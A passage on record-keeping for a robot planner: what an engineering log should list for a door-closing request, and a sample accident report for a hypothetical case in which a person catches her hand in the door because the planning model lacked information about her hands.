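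The engineering log should contain the material behind those sentences. For the first request, it would list the two goals, the state before the request (door closed, robot in the office), the effects the planner expected (door open, noise in the office), and what the sensors registered afterwards. The log can also include the results of the means test, marked as calculations so that nobody mistakes them for observations.

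Now suppose that the person closes the door on her own hand. The purpose of the request hasn't changed, but the cost of an error has, and an investigator can't go back and watch. The accident report could read:

> The robot asked her to close the door, and she caught her hand in it. The robot's goal list included protecting the office from noise, and closing the door was the only action in its plan that would do this. The planning model contained no information about where her hands were.
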